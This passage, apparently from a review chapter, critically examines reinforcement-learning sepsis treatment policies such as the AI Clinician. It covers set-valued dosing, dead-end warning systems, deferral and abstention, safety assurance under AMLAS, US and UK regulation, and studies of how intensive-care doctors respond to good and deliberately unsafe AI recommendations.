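The sepsis test used 20,940 MIMIC-III patients and the AI Clinician's 750 states. On a critical care doctor's advice, the researchers changed the fluid levels, raising the threshold for the top one from 530 mL to two litres in four hours. With a 5 percent margin, half the states had more than one dose on their list.

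The doubly robust estimate was 91.6 for the best single doses and 84.3 for the lists, a loss of 8 percent. A weighted version gave 92.2 and 89.7, a loss of 3 percent. These losses are for a mixture of choices, because the test spread 99 percent of the probability over the listed doses. The 8 percent loss already exceeds the 5 percent that the margin allows for the worst choice.

The scores are also implausibly high. The clinicians' score of 73.1 matches the group's 13.8 percent mortality if later rewards aren't discounted. By the same calculation, a score of 91.6 means about 4 percent mortality. The published results don't include how often the clinicians' actual dose was on the list, which would have been an easy check on how closely the lists resemble practice.

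Many of the lists made clinical sense, grouping similar amounts of fluid or similar vasopressor doses. But the algorithm also treated very high doses of both as nearly equivalent to giving nothing. Tang and colleagues suggest that some patients are so ill that their outcomes are similar with either option. The near-equivalence could also result from having few untreated patients among the very sick, as in the policies that Gottesman and colleagues studied. Either way, a list that includes both extremes is of little help to a doctor treating a patient in severe shock.

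Sicker states had shorter lists on average. The researchers suppose that the choice of dose matters less in stable patients, but the margin would produce the same pattern because it shrinks as a state's value falls. With rewards of ±100, a state worth 90 has a margin of 4.5 points, or about two percentage points of survival. A state worth 20, where about 60 percent of patients survive, has a margin of one point, or half a percentage point of survival. If death had scored 0 instead of −100, the margin at 60 percent survival would have been three percentage points. The length of a sick patient's list therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of reward scale.

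The rule fails in states with a negative value, where most patients would die. If the best dose has a value of −20, a five percent margin sets the threshold at 0.95 × −20 = −19, which even that dose does not meet. The algorithm then selects only the dose with the highest value.

### Close values and well-known values

A list built this way includes any dose whose estimated value is close to the best one, however little evidence supports the estimates. In the state of the heart-bypass patient from Ji and colleagues' replication, all six patients who got the policy's large doses survived, compared with 92 percent of those who got the most common treatment. If we use these survival rates as the values, a 5 percent margin excludes any treatment below 95 percent, including the most common one. The list then contains only the large doses, which would probably have harmed her.

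The 95 percent confidence interval for survival on those doses is 54 to 100 percent, which easily includes the 92 percent, so a doctor who saw it would not conclude that the larger doses were better. If the doctor saw only a list with one entry, they might well conclude that the alternatives were clearly worse.

Most of the table has too little data to support a 5 percent margin. At 80 percent survival, that margin is four percentage points. Measuring the difference between two doses to within four points takes about 770 patients on each dose, but the AI Clinician's records have roughly ten per combination. Many of the entries are therefore due to chance.

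Patients with the least data can get the shortest lists of doses. Tang and colleagues keep the AI Clinician's five-count rule, and if no dose passes it, their policy offers only the most frequent one. A patient whose state appears 12 times in the records could therefore get a one-dose list that looks the same as one based on thousands of patients.

It would be safer to keep every dose that the records don't show to be worse. Liu and colleagues take this approach by labeling doses as accepted, rejected or unobserved, though their test rejected doses far too readily. With a sound test, the bypass patient's list would include both treatments, and the list for a patient in a very rare state would include nearly all 25 doses. That second list would be useless for choosing a dose, but it would accurately reflect how little evidence there is. It would also need to show the number of recorded patients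 for each dose, because a long list can mean either that the doses work equally well or that nobody knows which are better.

### Warning against treatments

Records may be enough to show that a treatment is dangerous even when they can't show which treatment is best. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) describes a warning system built on this idea. The system estimates the risk that a treatment will lead to a *dead end*, a state from which the patient will die whatever anyone does.

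It uses two networks. The first learns from a reward of −1 for death and 0 for everything else, without discounting. Its value for a treatment, with the sign reversed, is the lowest achievable probability of death after that treatment:

−Q_D(s, a) = P(dead end next) + P(death next) + P(later death despite the best care)

If these three probabilities are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.15, the minimum risk of death is 0.30. Fatemi and colleagues prove that a policy is safe, by their definition, if it never chooses a treatment with a probability greater than one minus this risk, which is 0.70 here. The second network learns from a reward of +1 for recovery and serves as a cross-check.

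In theory, a dead end has a value of exactly −1 in the first network and 0 in the second, but the researchers use looser thresholds. They raise a red flag when the first value is at most −0.25 and the second at most 0.75. The thresholds for a yellow flag are −0.15 and 0.85. They apply these thresholds to the median value across all 25 treatments for a patient's state, so that one badly wrong estimate can't decide the result.

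The system was trained on MIMIC-III and tested on 2,660 patients who survived and 282 who died. The table gives the share of patients with a flagged state.

| Hours before the end of the record | Red, died | Red, survived | Yellow, died | Yellow, survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 2.7% | 0.2% | 9.7% | 1.5% |
| 24 | 10.6% | 0.1% | 13.4% | 1.4% |
| 12 | 14.7% | 0.2% | 17.1% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 22.0% | 0.3% | 17.6% | 1.5% |

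Red flags were rare among survivors, but about 60 percent of the patients who died had no flag of either colour four hours before their records ended.

A flag doesn't mean death is unavoidable, since a red one requires an estimated risk of only 25 percent. The researchers also looked at 151 patients with at least 24 hours of records before their first flag, red or yellow, and 16 hours after it. Of these, 77 survived. Survivors and patients who died had similar estimated values and SOFA scores before the flag, but diverged afterwards. Fatemi and colleagues take this divergence, and the higher estimated values of other treatments, as a sign that better choices were available. That conclusion is justified only if the records contain everything that influenced the doctors, but the records leave some of it out.

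End-of-life decisions are an obvious gap, because a record can end when staff disconnect life support or the patient asks to stop treatment. The paper includes notes from three patients who died, and in each case families or staff discussed or chose comfort care. For one patient, the estimated value fell sharply between the fifth and sixth time steps, and the nurse's note from the sixth already mentioned a possible move to comfort care. The researchers read such notes as confirmation that dead ends exist, but the networks may partly have learned to recognise patients whose doctors are about to stop treatment. If staff then stopped treatment because of a flag, the flag would help cause the death it predicted. Fatemi and colleagues warn that nobody should use the flags alone to withhold care.

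### Earlier warnings and more of them

The first system uses average outcomes, which can hide a small chance of disaster. *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) estimates the full distribution of outcomes for each treatment and averages only the worst part, a measure called conditional value at risk. With α at 0.1, for example, the method draws 1,000 values from the estimated distribution and averages the lowest 100. Conditional value at risk is never higher than the ordinary average, so for a given threshold it raises flags at least as early. The method also adds the penalty from conservative Q-learning.

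The paper tests both systems on hourly data from MIMIC-IV, using thresholds of −0.5 and 0.5 for the new system. On average, the new system raised its first flag about ten hours earlier than the other. The paper also reports the share of patients who were never flagged, and the following counts come from that share.

| System | Flagged among 167 who died | Flagged among 1,070 survivors | Share of flagged patients who died |
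|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68 | 118 | 37% |
| New, α = 1 | 97 | 175 | 36% |
| New, α = 0.5 | 129 | 364 | 26% |
| New, α = 0.1 | 152 | 744 | 17% |
| New, α = 0.05 | 159 | 855 | 16% |

With α at 1, the new system uses the full average, which gives the worst cases no extra weight. It flagged 29 more of the patients who died, but also 57 more survivors, so about the same share of its flags were correct. Finding more deaths at similar accuracy is an improvement, but it can't come from attention to the worst cases. Lower values of α find more deaths mainly by flagging more people. At 0.05, the system flagged 82 percent of all patients, and 16 percent of those died, compared with 13.5 percent of the whole group. A flag was therefore not very informative, although the absence of one was reassuring, since only eight of the 223 unflagged patients died. Flagging more readily also explains some of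 the earlier warning, because flags came earlier in survivors too.

Neither system distinguishes a dangerous treatment from one with little data. The new system's range of outcomes describes how unpredictable patients are, and a network can give a narrow range for a patient unlike any in its training data. The original system tends to overestimate the value of untried treatments, as Fatemi and colleagues acknowledge, and so tends not to raise warnings when it should. The conservative penalty has the opposite effect and can make an untried treatment look deadly. A flag may therefore appear because patients died on a treatment or because hardly anyone received it.

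Killian and colleagues tested the effect of having less data by retraining both systems on random samples of the training patients. They scored the systems by the area under the curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfectly separating survivors from the rest. With a tenth of the patients, the new system's score fell from 0.79 to 0.68 and the original's from 0.66 to 0.54. But random sampling reduces every kind of patient by about the same proportion, so the test doesn't show how the systems perform on a rare kind of patient in a large database.

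### Handing over before it is too late

*Deferral* means leaving some decisions to a clinician. Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, point out that earlier methods consider each decision separately and look only at its immediate result. Suppose a policy gives too much fluid at 08:00 and the patient's lungs have filled by noon. A method that defers only when the patient's condition looks bad will hand over at noon, when the doctor faces a harder problem than she would have at 08:00.

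Their method compares two futures. In one the system chooses the next treatment, and in the other the clinician does. In both, system and clinician share the later decisions according to the deferral rule itself. The system defers if

P(value if the system acts now < value if the clinician acts now − c) > τ

where c is the cost of the clinician's time and τ (tau) is a safety threshold. Because today's comparison depends on who decides later, the algorithm works backwards from the last step. To find the probability, it draws many versions of the transition probabilities that are compatible with the records, and counts how often deferring now comes out ahead.

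Joshi and colleagues did not test this on sepsis. One of their simulations has eight states, one of which loses five points while the others gain one each. The policy under test made bad choices in three states that lead to the penalized one. The new method deferred in those three states, while a version that looked one step ahead deferred too late to prevent the loss.

| Test | Policy alone | Clinician alone | With deferral | Share of decisions deferred |
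|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-state simulation | −1.8 | 5.5 | 8.0 | 51% |
| Diabetes simulator | 13.2 | 34.2 | 36.9 | 40% |
| HIV records, first case | 5.8 | 14.1 | 14.8 | 34% |
| HIV records, second case | 3.3 | 5.6 | 8.8 | 46% |

The combination scored higher than either alone, though in the first HIV case the margins of error overlap. In the diabetes simulator, looking one step ahead did almost as well (36.8), probably because insulin acts quickly. The "clinician" was a computed policy in the simulators and a standard drug regimen in the HIV tests, so these results can't show how well a doctor would do after taking over a patient from a system.

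Drawing many versions of the transition probabilities makes some allowance for thin data. In the first HIV case, the score fell from 14.8 to 9.3 when the researchers used only one version. But the rule hands the decision to the clinician only when the clinician is probably better, so the system can keep decisions that rest on poor evidence. Suppose three similar patients received the policy's dose and all survived, while two received the clinicians' usual dose and one survived. If every survival rate was equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the clinicians' dose is better is one in seven. With τ at 0.5, the system would keep the decision even though it has data on only five patients.

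Joshi and colleagues split the uncertainty at each deferral into ordinary unpredictability and uncertainty from limited data. In the two examples they print, limited data accounted for about 1 percent of the total. They suggest that a clinician who sees a high share from limited data in a rare case could consult several experts.

### Declining when the records are thin

A system that uses *abstention* goes further and gives no recommendation when it fails some test of reliability. Its *coverage* is the share of decisions on which it does give advice. Reducing coverage is intended to lower the error rate on those decisions.

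Whether declining to advise reduces the error rate depends on the test used to decide when to decline. Suppose a system makes 900 recommendations for common types of patients, of which 5 percent are bad, and 100 for rare types, of which 40 percent are bad. The overall error rate is 8.5 percent. If the system declines to advise on the 100 rare patients, coverage is 90 percent and the error rate falls to 5 percent. If it instead declines in 100 common cases where the two best doses are nearly tied, coverage is the same but the error rate rises to about 9 percent. A system that declines when the doses have close values can therefore withhold advice where the choice hardly matters and still give its worst recommendations.

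The simplest test suited to rare patients is a count of similar cases. In Ji and colleagues' replication, a system that required 20 examples would make no recommendation in most of the 100 states with the least common recommendations, reducing its coverage by roughly a quarter. No one can tell from the records alone how much this would lower the error rate.

Recent work has produced measures that could serve the same purpose for systems without a table. *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (2025) estimates how densely the records cover each region and uses the estimate to keep a policy for reducing heart-pump support away from sparse regions. The guardian that Yan and colleagues built for sepsis does something similar. Both use the measure to change what the policy chooses, but a system could also use it to withhold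 a recommendation when a patient is already in a sparse region.

Disagreement within an ensemble could also be used to decide when a policy should abstain. Pei and colleagues' language-model system already filters its proposals this way, but it drops the filter if no proposal would pass, which is when it should abstain.

*Conformal prediction*, one of the tools in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025), can attach a guarantee to a prediction. In the basic version, researchers measure a model's errors on patients held back from training, find the size that 90 percent of those errors fall within, and add a margin of that size on either side of each new prediction. About 90 percent of the resulting intervals will contain the true outcome if new patients resemble the held-back ones. A system could then decline to recommend a dose when the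 interval is too wide or includes an unacceptable risk.

The 90 percent is an average over all patients, though. If common patients make up 98 percent of the total and the intervals are right for 91 percent of them, the intervals can be right for only 40 percent of the rest and still average about 90 percent. Applying the method to a new policy also requires reweighting patients who received other doses. *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* explains that such weights fail in sparse regions because they can become enormous there and because estimates of what clinicians would have done are least accurate there.

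A test of coverage must exclude artificial records, such as those that Kumar and colleagues add for rare treatments. If a count or density measure included them, a rare treatment would seem well supported. Their system also has a language model write a rationale for its advice, so it would fluently explain a recommendation it should have declined to make.

Abstention makes a policy easier to evaluate. When the system recommends no dose, the doctor decides as before, so the importance-sampling ratio for that step is 1. If doctor and policy agree on 60 percent of doses, independently at each step, only about five of 3,855 patients match the policy through a 13-step stay. If the system recommends a dose at only three of the 13 steps, about 830 patients match.

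## Safety assurance of the AI Clinician before clinical use

Safety engineers start by working out how a system could injure a patient. They then write a requirement to prevent each injury and collect evidence that the system meets it. They combine these into a *safety case*, a written argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. Some of the AI Clinician's developers tried part of this process with engineers at the University of York.

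### From hazard to requirement to evidence

The York method, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), has six stages, which are set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applies some of them to the AI Clinician.

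| AMLAS stage | What it involves | What happened for the AI Clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Describe the system, its setting and its hazards | Clinicians defined four hazards |
| Safety requirements | Turn each hazard into something measurable | Four rules about doses |
| Data management | Check that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Not repeated, and left to the 2018 paper |
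| Model learning | Train a model to meet the requirements | Retraining with penalties |
| Verification | Test on data hidden from the developers, or prove properties mathematically | Counts of unsafe decisions in the training data |
| Deployment | Test the whole system in use and monitor it | Left for later |

A complete AMLAS safety case contains 34 documents and sets of results. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents one for an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians.

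Hawkins and colleagues wrote mainly for supervised learning, in which every training example has a right answer, such as whether a photograph contains a pedestrian. A hospital record doesn't show which dose would have been right, and experts disagree on the best doses for sepsis, so Festor's team instead defined doses that were clearly wrong.

### Four hazardous scenarios

*Rewards and reprimands* (2022), a University of York blog post by two of the researchers, says the work began when Yan Jia, a safety researcher at York, noticed that the AI Clinician had no hard-coded rules against obviously dangerous doses. The team's clinicians then described situations in which a patient gets far too little or far too much of either treatment. Two of the descriptions use central venous pressure (CVP), the pressure in the large veins near the heart and a rough guide to how full the circulation is.

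| Scenario | Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | Data points with this condition | Unsafe decisions by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mean arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor, and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (53.7%) |
| B | Mean arterial pressure above 95 | Maximum vasopressor dose, over 0.65 µg/kg/min | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C | Mean arterial pressure of 55 or less, CVP of 5 or less | No fluid | 661 | 356 (53.8%) |
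| D | Mean arterial pressure of 75 or more, CVP of 15 or more, over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Maximum fluid dose, over 240 mL an hour | 9,409 | 3,517 (37.4%) |

The dataset contained 984,269 data points from MIMIC-III. This is almost exactly four times the number of four-hour steps in the 2018 dataset, which suggests that the team used one-hour steps. The top dose levels are also higher than in 2018. The tested version therefore probably differed from the published AI Clinician.

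### Comparing the policy with clinicians

For each scenario, the team counted how often clinicians made the unsafe decision and how often the policy would have recommended it for the same N data points. They compared the two proportions with a z-test:

z = (p_AI − p_clinicians) / √(p(1 − p) × 2/N)

where p is the average of the two proportions. A z below about −1.96 means that, if the true rates were equal, a gap this large in either direction would occur less than 5 percent of the time.

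The policy made significantly fewer unsafe decisions than clinicians in scenarios A, B and D, but the difference in C was not significant. Scenario C has only 661 data points, so a difference must exceed five percentage points to be significant, whereas about 0.8 points is enough in scenario A. The team repeated the tests with a range of blood pressure thresholds.

These tests make the results look more certain than they are. The formula treats every data point as independent, but one patient whose blood pressure stays at 50 for six hours can supply six data points. The policy's errors are also likely to cluster, because it looks up doses in a table and gives the same dose to every patient in the same state.

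The team then retrained the policy with a 30-point penalty for each unsafe decision, a figure they chose by trial and error.

| | Unsafe decisions | Share of all data points | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.2% | 0 |
| Original policy | 20,079 | 2.0% | 99.5 |
| Retrained policy | 18,929 | 1.9% | 90 |

The clinicians' total is lower than the sum of their counts for the four scenarios, presumably because some decisions belong to two of them. The retrained policy made 12 percent fewer unsafe decisions than clinicians, but only 6 percent fewer than the original policy. It still made nearly 19,000 hazardous recommendations, and the team counted them in the data it had used for training.

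### Why most hazardous choices remained

A penalty discourages a dose without forbidding it. If survival still earns +100 and death −100, a 30-point penalty is equivalent to a 15-percentage-point drop in survival, so the policy will still recommend a hazardous dose if its estimated survival advantage is larger than that. In the earlier example of 40 patients in one state, leaving patients untreated scored 40 points more than high doses. With the penalty, it would still score ten points more.

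Grouping patients into states can weaken the penalty further. If a tenth of the untreated patients in a state had a pressure below 55, the average penalty for withholding treatment in that state would be only three points, and the policy couldn't give those patients a different dose from the others.

A policy can also avoid a penalty without treating the patient properly. In scenario A, any dose of vasopressor counts as safe, however small. The retrained policy recommended low doses of vasopressor more often than the original did, which Festor and colleagues interpret as a possible attempt to correct untreated low blood pressure. Such a dose may be right for some patients and far too weak for others, but it counts as safe in both cases.

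A hard rule would remove all the recommendations that match the four scenarios. The system could block the dose and hand the decision to a doctor, which would also suit patients who have a good reason for unusual treatment. But neither rules nor penalties can cover a hazard that nobody has thought of. Festor and colleagues list several that they haven't yet included, such as giving large amounts of fluid to patients with heart failure or fluid in the lungs. In 2020, Habli and colleagues had raised another hazard, that the AI Clinician's Markov assumption could lead it to recommend sudden changes in vasopressor dose.

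### What the estimated values imply

A value of 99.5 implies that about one patient in 400 would die, if later rewards aren't discounted. With the 2018 discount, no stay longer than a single step could score that high. The middle half of the 2,000 bootstrap estimates were also all 99.5. This lack of spread suggests that a few survivors with very large weights determined the result.

The clinicians' value of 0 is also hard to believe. On that scale, it means that half of all patients die, but only about 19 percent of the 2018 group died within 90 days.

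Festor and colleagues conclude that the usual trade-off between safety and performance is "not really apparent here," but the scores are too unreliable to show whether the added safety reduced performance. The retrained policy's value includes the penalties, so, as they point out, it should be somewhat lower, but the drop looks too small. If the group had about 17,000 admissions, as in 2018, 18,929 unsafe decisions would lower the score by an average of 33 points per admission. Even if everyone survived, the policy would then score about 67 rather than 90, unless it kept patients out of the dangerous conditions.

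### Was the clinician's decision unsafe?

The York blog post calls the chosen scenarios "unquestionably dangerous", but the published paper notes that there is no agreed threshold for low or high blood pressure, that some patients with brain injuries need a high pressure, and that CVP is a poor measure of how much fluid a patient has.

Clinicians made the "unsafe" choice in more than half of the cases in scenario A, which suggests that many of them had a reason. The team trained a separate model to identify these patients, who tended to have low SOFA scores and low lactate. Doctors may have tolerated low blood pressure in people who were otherwise fairly well. The team also acknowledges that some dying patients remained in the data despite the exclusions, which would inflate the clinicians' count of unsafe choices.

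A policy whose inputs omit good reasons for withholding treatment can withhold it less often than doctors do and still be more dangerous. Suppose there are 1,000 data points with low blood pressure, and in 500 of them there is a good reason not to treat. Doctors leave those 500 untreated, plus 30 others by mistake, for a total of 530. The policy recommends no treatment for 480, split evenly between the two groups. It appears safer than the doctors, but 240 of its recommendations are errors, compared with their 30.

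Scenario D is more likely to contain mistakes. Clinicians were more likely to give large volumes of fluid to patients who were already overloaded and producing little urine. The researchers describe this as a common decision that can be harmful and may not help the kidneys.

### Proving things about a sepsis policy

AMLAS also allows formal verification, in which a computer proves that a model has a given property. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applies this to a policy that treats simulated patients in ICU-Sepsis, the public test environment built by Choudhary and colleagues.

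Probabilistic model checking calculates the exact probability of an event, such as survival, under a given policy. Once the policy has fixed the dose in every state, the transition probabilities determine how likely each course of illness is, and the software includes every possible course in its calculation. It can also calculate probabilities that depend on the order of events, such as the probability that a patient survives without ever entering a state with a high SOFA score.

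| Property of the ICU-Sepsis model | Proved result |
|---|---|
| Survival under the best possible policy | 87.5% |
| Survival under the worst possible policy | 63.3% |
| Survival without ever reaching a SOFA score in the top quarter, under the best policy for this goal | 46.7% |
| Patients who reach a SOFA score in the top quarter, whatever the policy | at least 44.3% |

Gross then trained a neural network to copy the best policy and improved it with reinforcement learning. During this training, a *shield* checked each action and replaced any that was not optimal in the model. The finished policy reached the 87.5 percent maximum.

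These results need no importance sampling and have no margin of error, but they are proofs about the model and may not hold for patients. The model's probabilities come from MIMIC-III, so they reflect hidden confounding and lucky outcomes. If a harmful dose looks best by chance, the proof will confirm that it is best and the shield will enforce it. The best-case figure of 87.5 percent is therefore probably too high for real patients, and the worst-case figure too low. Hawkins and colleagues require developers to show that a formal model is valid, and nobody has done so for this one.

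The analysis found that in 93.4 percent of states, the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours influenced the policy's choice more than any other input, which a survival score would not have shown. Gross suggests that the policy may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose rather than respond to the patient's condition. Alternatively, because the network received only about 700 different sets of inputs, it may have used the fluid figure simply to identify the state. Either way, the policy could fail in hospitals that record fluids poorly, as many of the eRI units did.

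### What a safety case would need for rare patients

The four hazardous scenarios are defined by blood pressure, fluid and CVP, not by how many similar patients the records contain. A policy could therefore avoid all four and still make a baseless recommendation for a patient with ordinary blood pressure and a very unusual illness.

Formal verification has a similar gap. ICU-Sepsis leaves out states in which every dose had fewer than 20 examples, so the proofs don't cover some of the rarest conditions. In the remaining states, the software assigns each patient the average measurements for that state. A state with an average blood pressure of 70 can contain patients at 50, and a proof about "low blood pressure states" would miss them.

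Hawkins and colleagues warn that machine learning developers often leave requirements implicit in the data, which doesn't work for rare events. An explicit requirement for the AI Clinician might be to recommend a dose only if at least 20 different patients in a similar condition received it and the new patient is within a set distance of them. Clinicians and engineers would have to justify both limits.

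The developers would then need to identify the gaps in their data. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a system that recognises 43 road signs in seven types of weather, at seven times of day and with eight degrees of obstruction. Its developers should find out which of the 16,856 combinations have no examples and explain why those gaps are acceptable. The AI Clinician's table has 18,750 combinations of state and dose, so a similar check would be practical.

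Testing safety in rare groups takes many patients. If reviewers examine the recommendations for 30 patients with liver failure and find no dangerous ones, the true rate of dangerous recommendations could still be as high as about 10 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 patients with no dangerous recommendations. No hospital will have enough cases of very rare conditions, so the safety case for those patients would have to rely on the system declining to advise.

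Monitoring would therefore have to continue during use. Hawkins and colleagues describe a self-driving car that returns control to the driver when the light falls below the level its developers planned for. A sepsis system could similarly leave the decision to clinicians when a patient's measurements are too far from the training data. Habli and colleagues point out that a system changes the clinical setting once people start using it. A safety case written before launch can't anticipate all of those changes, so staff would also need to record errors and update it.

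### Rules in the United States and Britain

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts software that supports clinical decisions if it meets four conditions, which the FDA interprets in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 29, 2026). The guidance doesn't mention the AI Clinician, so the right-hand column below is an inference from its examples.

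| Condition for exemption | Would the AI Clinician meet it? |
|---|---|
| It doesn't analyse medical images, signals or patterns of repeated measurements | Probably not, because the FDA counts hourly heart-rate readings as a pattern |
| It works from medical information, such as test results or treatment guidelines | Only in part, because patterns don't qualify |
| It supports a professional's judgement rather than issuing a specific directive | Probably not, because it recommends a single dose |
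| It lets the professional review the basis of the advice independently | Probably not, because treating septic shock is urgent |

Software has to meet all four conditions to avoid counting as a device, so the AI Clinician would very likely count as one. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This policy is unlikely to apply to sepsis dosing, where several treatments are often reasonable.

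A set-valued policy, which suggests several doses, would have a better chance of meeting the third condition. One of the FDA's examples of exempt software uses a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry to suggest several intravenous fluids. But a list of doses would still fail the fourth condition in an emergency, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning. This is partly why the FDA lists sepsis alarm software as a device.

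The guidance also recommends telling users about groups of patients in whom the software's performance is untested or highly variable, and about missing or unexpected inputs. This would be useful for rare patients, but the FDA offers it as a way to meet the fourth condition, not as a rule for every device. The guidance is not binding and doesn't set out what evidence a device needs for approval.

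In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) treats many programs like the AI Clinician as medical devices. The MHRA's *Software and artificial intelligence (AI) as a medical device*, updated in February 2025, directs manufacturers to guidance on defining a product's intended purpose and on reporting incidents. Reportable incidents can include indirect harm, which could include harm from a doctor following a program's bad advice. The MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada have also agreed on principles for good machine learning practice.

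British rules are still changing. The MHRA published a reform plan in 2022 and has since run AI Airlock, a programme in which it works with developers to see how current regulation performs in practice. The *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*, which covers April 2025 to March 2026, acknowledges that AI raises questions that the existing frameworks were not designed to address.

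## How clinicians respond to good and bad recommendations

Doctors who make the final decision can protect patients from bad advice only if they recognise it as bad. Most of the evidence on how often they do comes from the Imperial College London group that developed the AI Clinician and a Pittsburgh group that rebuilt it.

### Prescribing with the AI Clinician's advice

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose hourly doses of fluid and vasopressor for patients shown on a computer screen. The 24 patients came from MIMIC-III. Twelve were typical, each close to the centre of a large cluster. The researchers picked the other 12 so that the AI Clinician agreed with the original doctors on both doses in some cases, and on one or neither in others. Each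 doctor completed four practice cases and then 12 test cases, spread over four conditions.

| Condition | What doctors saw besides the patient's data | Average shift in fluid (mL per hour) | Average shift in vasopressor (µg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | – | – |
| Peers | Doses that past doctors gave to patients in the same state | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI | The AI Clinician's recommended doses | 90 | 0.05 |
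| AI with explanation | The same doses, with five measurements that helped to place the patient in her state | 85 | 0.05 |

The shift is the difference, in either direction, from what doctors chose at baseline for the same patient. Some of it may be ordinary variation between doctors. The shifts were statistically significant for the AI's advice, with or without an explanation, but not for the peers' doses. This is only weak evidence that doctors trust a machine more than their colleagues, because the AI and the peers suggested different doses.

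A shift of 90 mL an hour adds up to 360 mL over four hours, enough to move a patient from no fluid to the AI Clinician's second-highest level. Nobody knows the right doses for these patients, so the experiment can't show whether the shifts would have helped them.

Adding explanations did not measurably change the effect of the advice. Doctors rated the explanations about 2 out of 5 for usefulness on average. Those who rated them highly were no more likely to follow the advice, and neither were those who were more enthusiastic about AI.

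The explanation would be a particular problem for an unusual patient. It listed the five measurements on which she was *closest* to the average for her state, and almost anyone is close to average on five measurements. A doctor treating a woman with liver failure might be reassured by her ordinary age, weight, temperature, sodium and heart rate, while the list left out the liver tests that set her apart.

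### Following part of a recommendation

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the AI Clinician using MIMIC-IV and showed its advice to 24 intensive-care clinicians. They chose four patients for whom the advice differed from what doctors had most often done for patients in the same state. An explanation based on the patient's measurements raised the advice's usefulness rating by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. Explanations also made clinicians more confident in their decisions, but didn't make them follow the advice more often. Everyone saw the plainest version first and the most detailed one last, so familiarity may explain some of the higher ratings.

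Some clinicians always ignored the advice, and others accepted at least part of it every time. A third group accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole. Many "negotiated" by following one part of a recommendation and rejecting or delaying another.

Off-policy evaluation assumes that the patient receives both recommended doses, which is a problem when clinicians negotiate with a recommendation by accepting only part of it. If a policy recommends less fluid and more vasopressor, a doctor who accepts only the fluid reduction may leave the patient with too little of both. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* calls the combination of system and clinician a joint policy, and the value estimates for the AI Clinician don't measure how well that joint policy performs.

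### Deliberately unsafe advice

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors notice dangerous advice. The study used a mock intensive care room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each of 38 doctors assessed six patients, prescribed doses, saw a recommendation and prescribed again. The researchers had invented all the recommendations. Four of the six were reasonable, and two were extreme underdoses or overdoses. One was to sharply raise the vasopressor dose for a patient with high blood pressure and infected, leaking heart valves. The doctors also said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

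| | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Number of recommendations | 152 | 76 |
| Doctors would stop it | 29% | 83% |
| Doctors wanted a second opinion after seeing it | 36% | 57% |
| Average change in fluid dose (mL per hour) | 80 | 40 |
| Average change in vasopressor dose (µg/kg/min) | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The paper's summary gives the rejection rate for unsafe advice as 92 percent, but this includes doctors who asked for a second opinion instead of stopping the dose. About 13 of the 76 unsafe doses would have gone ahead on the doctor's decision alone. If every request for a second opinion had led to a rejection, about six would still have gone ahead.

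Doctors who would stop a dose may still be influenced by it. The researchers measured influence as

(final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose)

which is 0 for a doctor who ignores the advice and 1 for a doctor who adopts it. This fraction did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. If a doctor plans to give 0.10 µg/kg/min and moves a fifth of the way towards the advice, a recommendation of 0.15 takes her to 0.11, but one of 0.60 takes her to 0.20.

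The test was easier than real practice in several ways. The unsafe doses were extreme, which the researchers say may have inflated the rate at which doctors stopped them. Doctors faced no time pressure and knew that nobody had yet tested the system on live patients.

A third of the recommendations in the simulation were also unsafe, far more than a hospital would tolerate. If only 20 of every 1,000 were unsafe and doctors behaved the same way, they would stop about 17 of the unsafe ones and 284 of the 980 safe ones. Nearly all the recommendations they stopped would be safe, and after months of this they might check less carefully or stop using the system.

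Colleagues can help doctors reject unsafe advice or push them to accept it. In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse tried up to three times to persuade the doctor to accept the dose. Two of the 38 doctors gave in, both junior. But junior doctors asked for a second opinion 70 percent of the time, and senior doctors 28 percent. As a result, the two groups stopped or referred unsafe advice at about the same rate (94 and 91 percent). That protection depends on a senior doctor being available, including at night.

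### Where doctors looked

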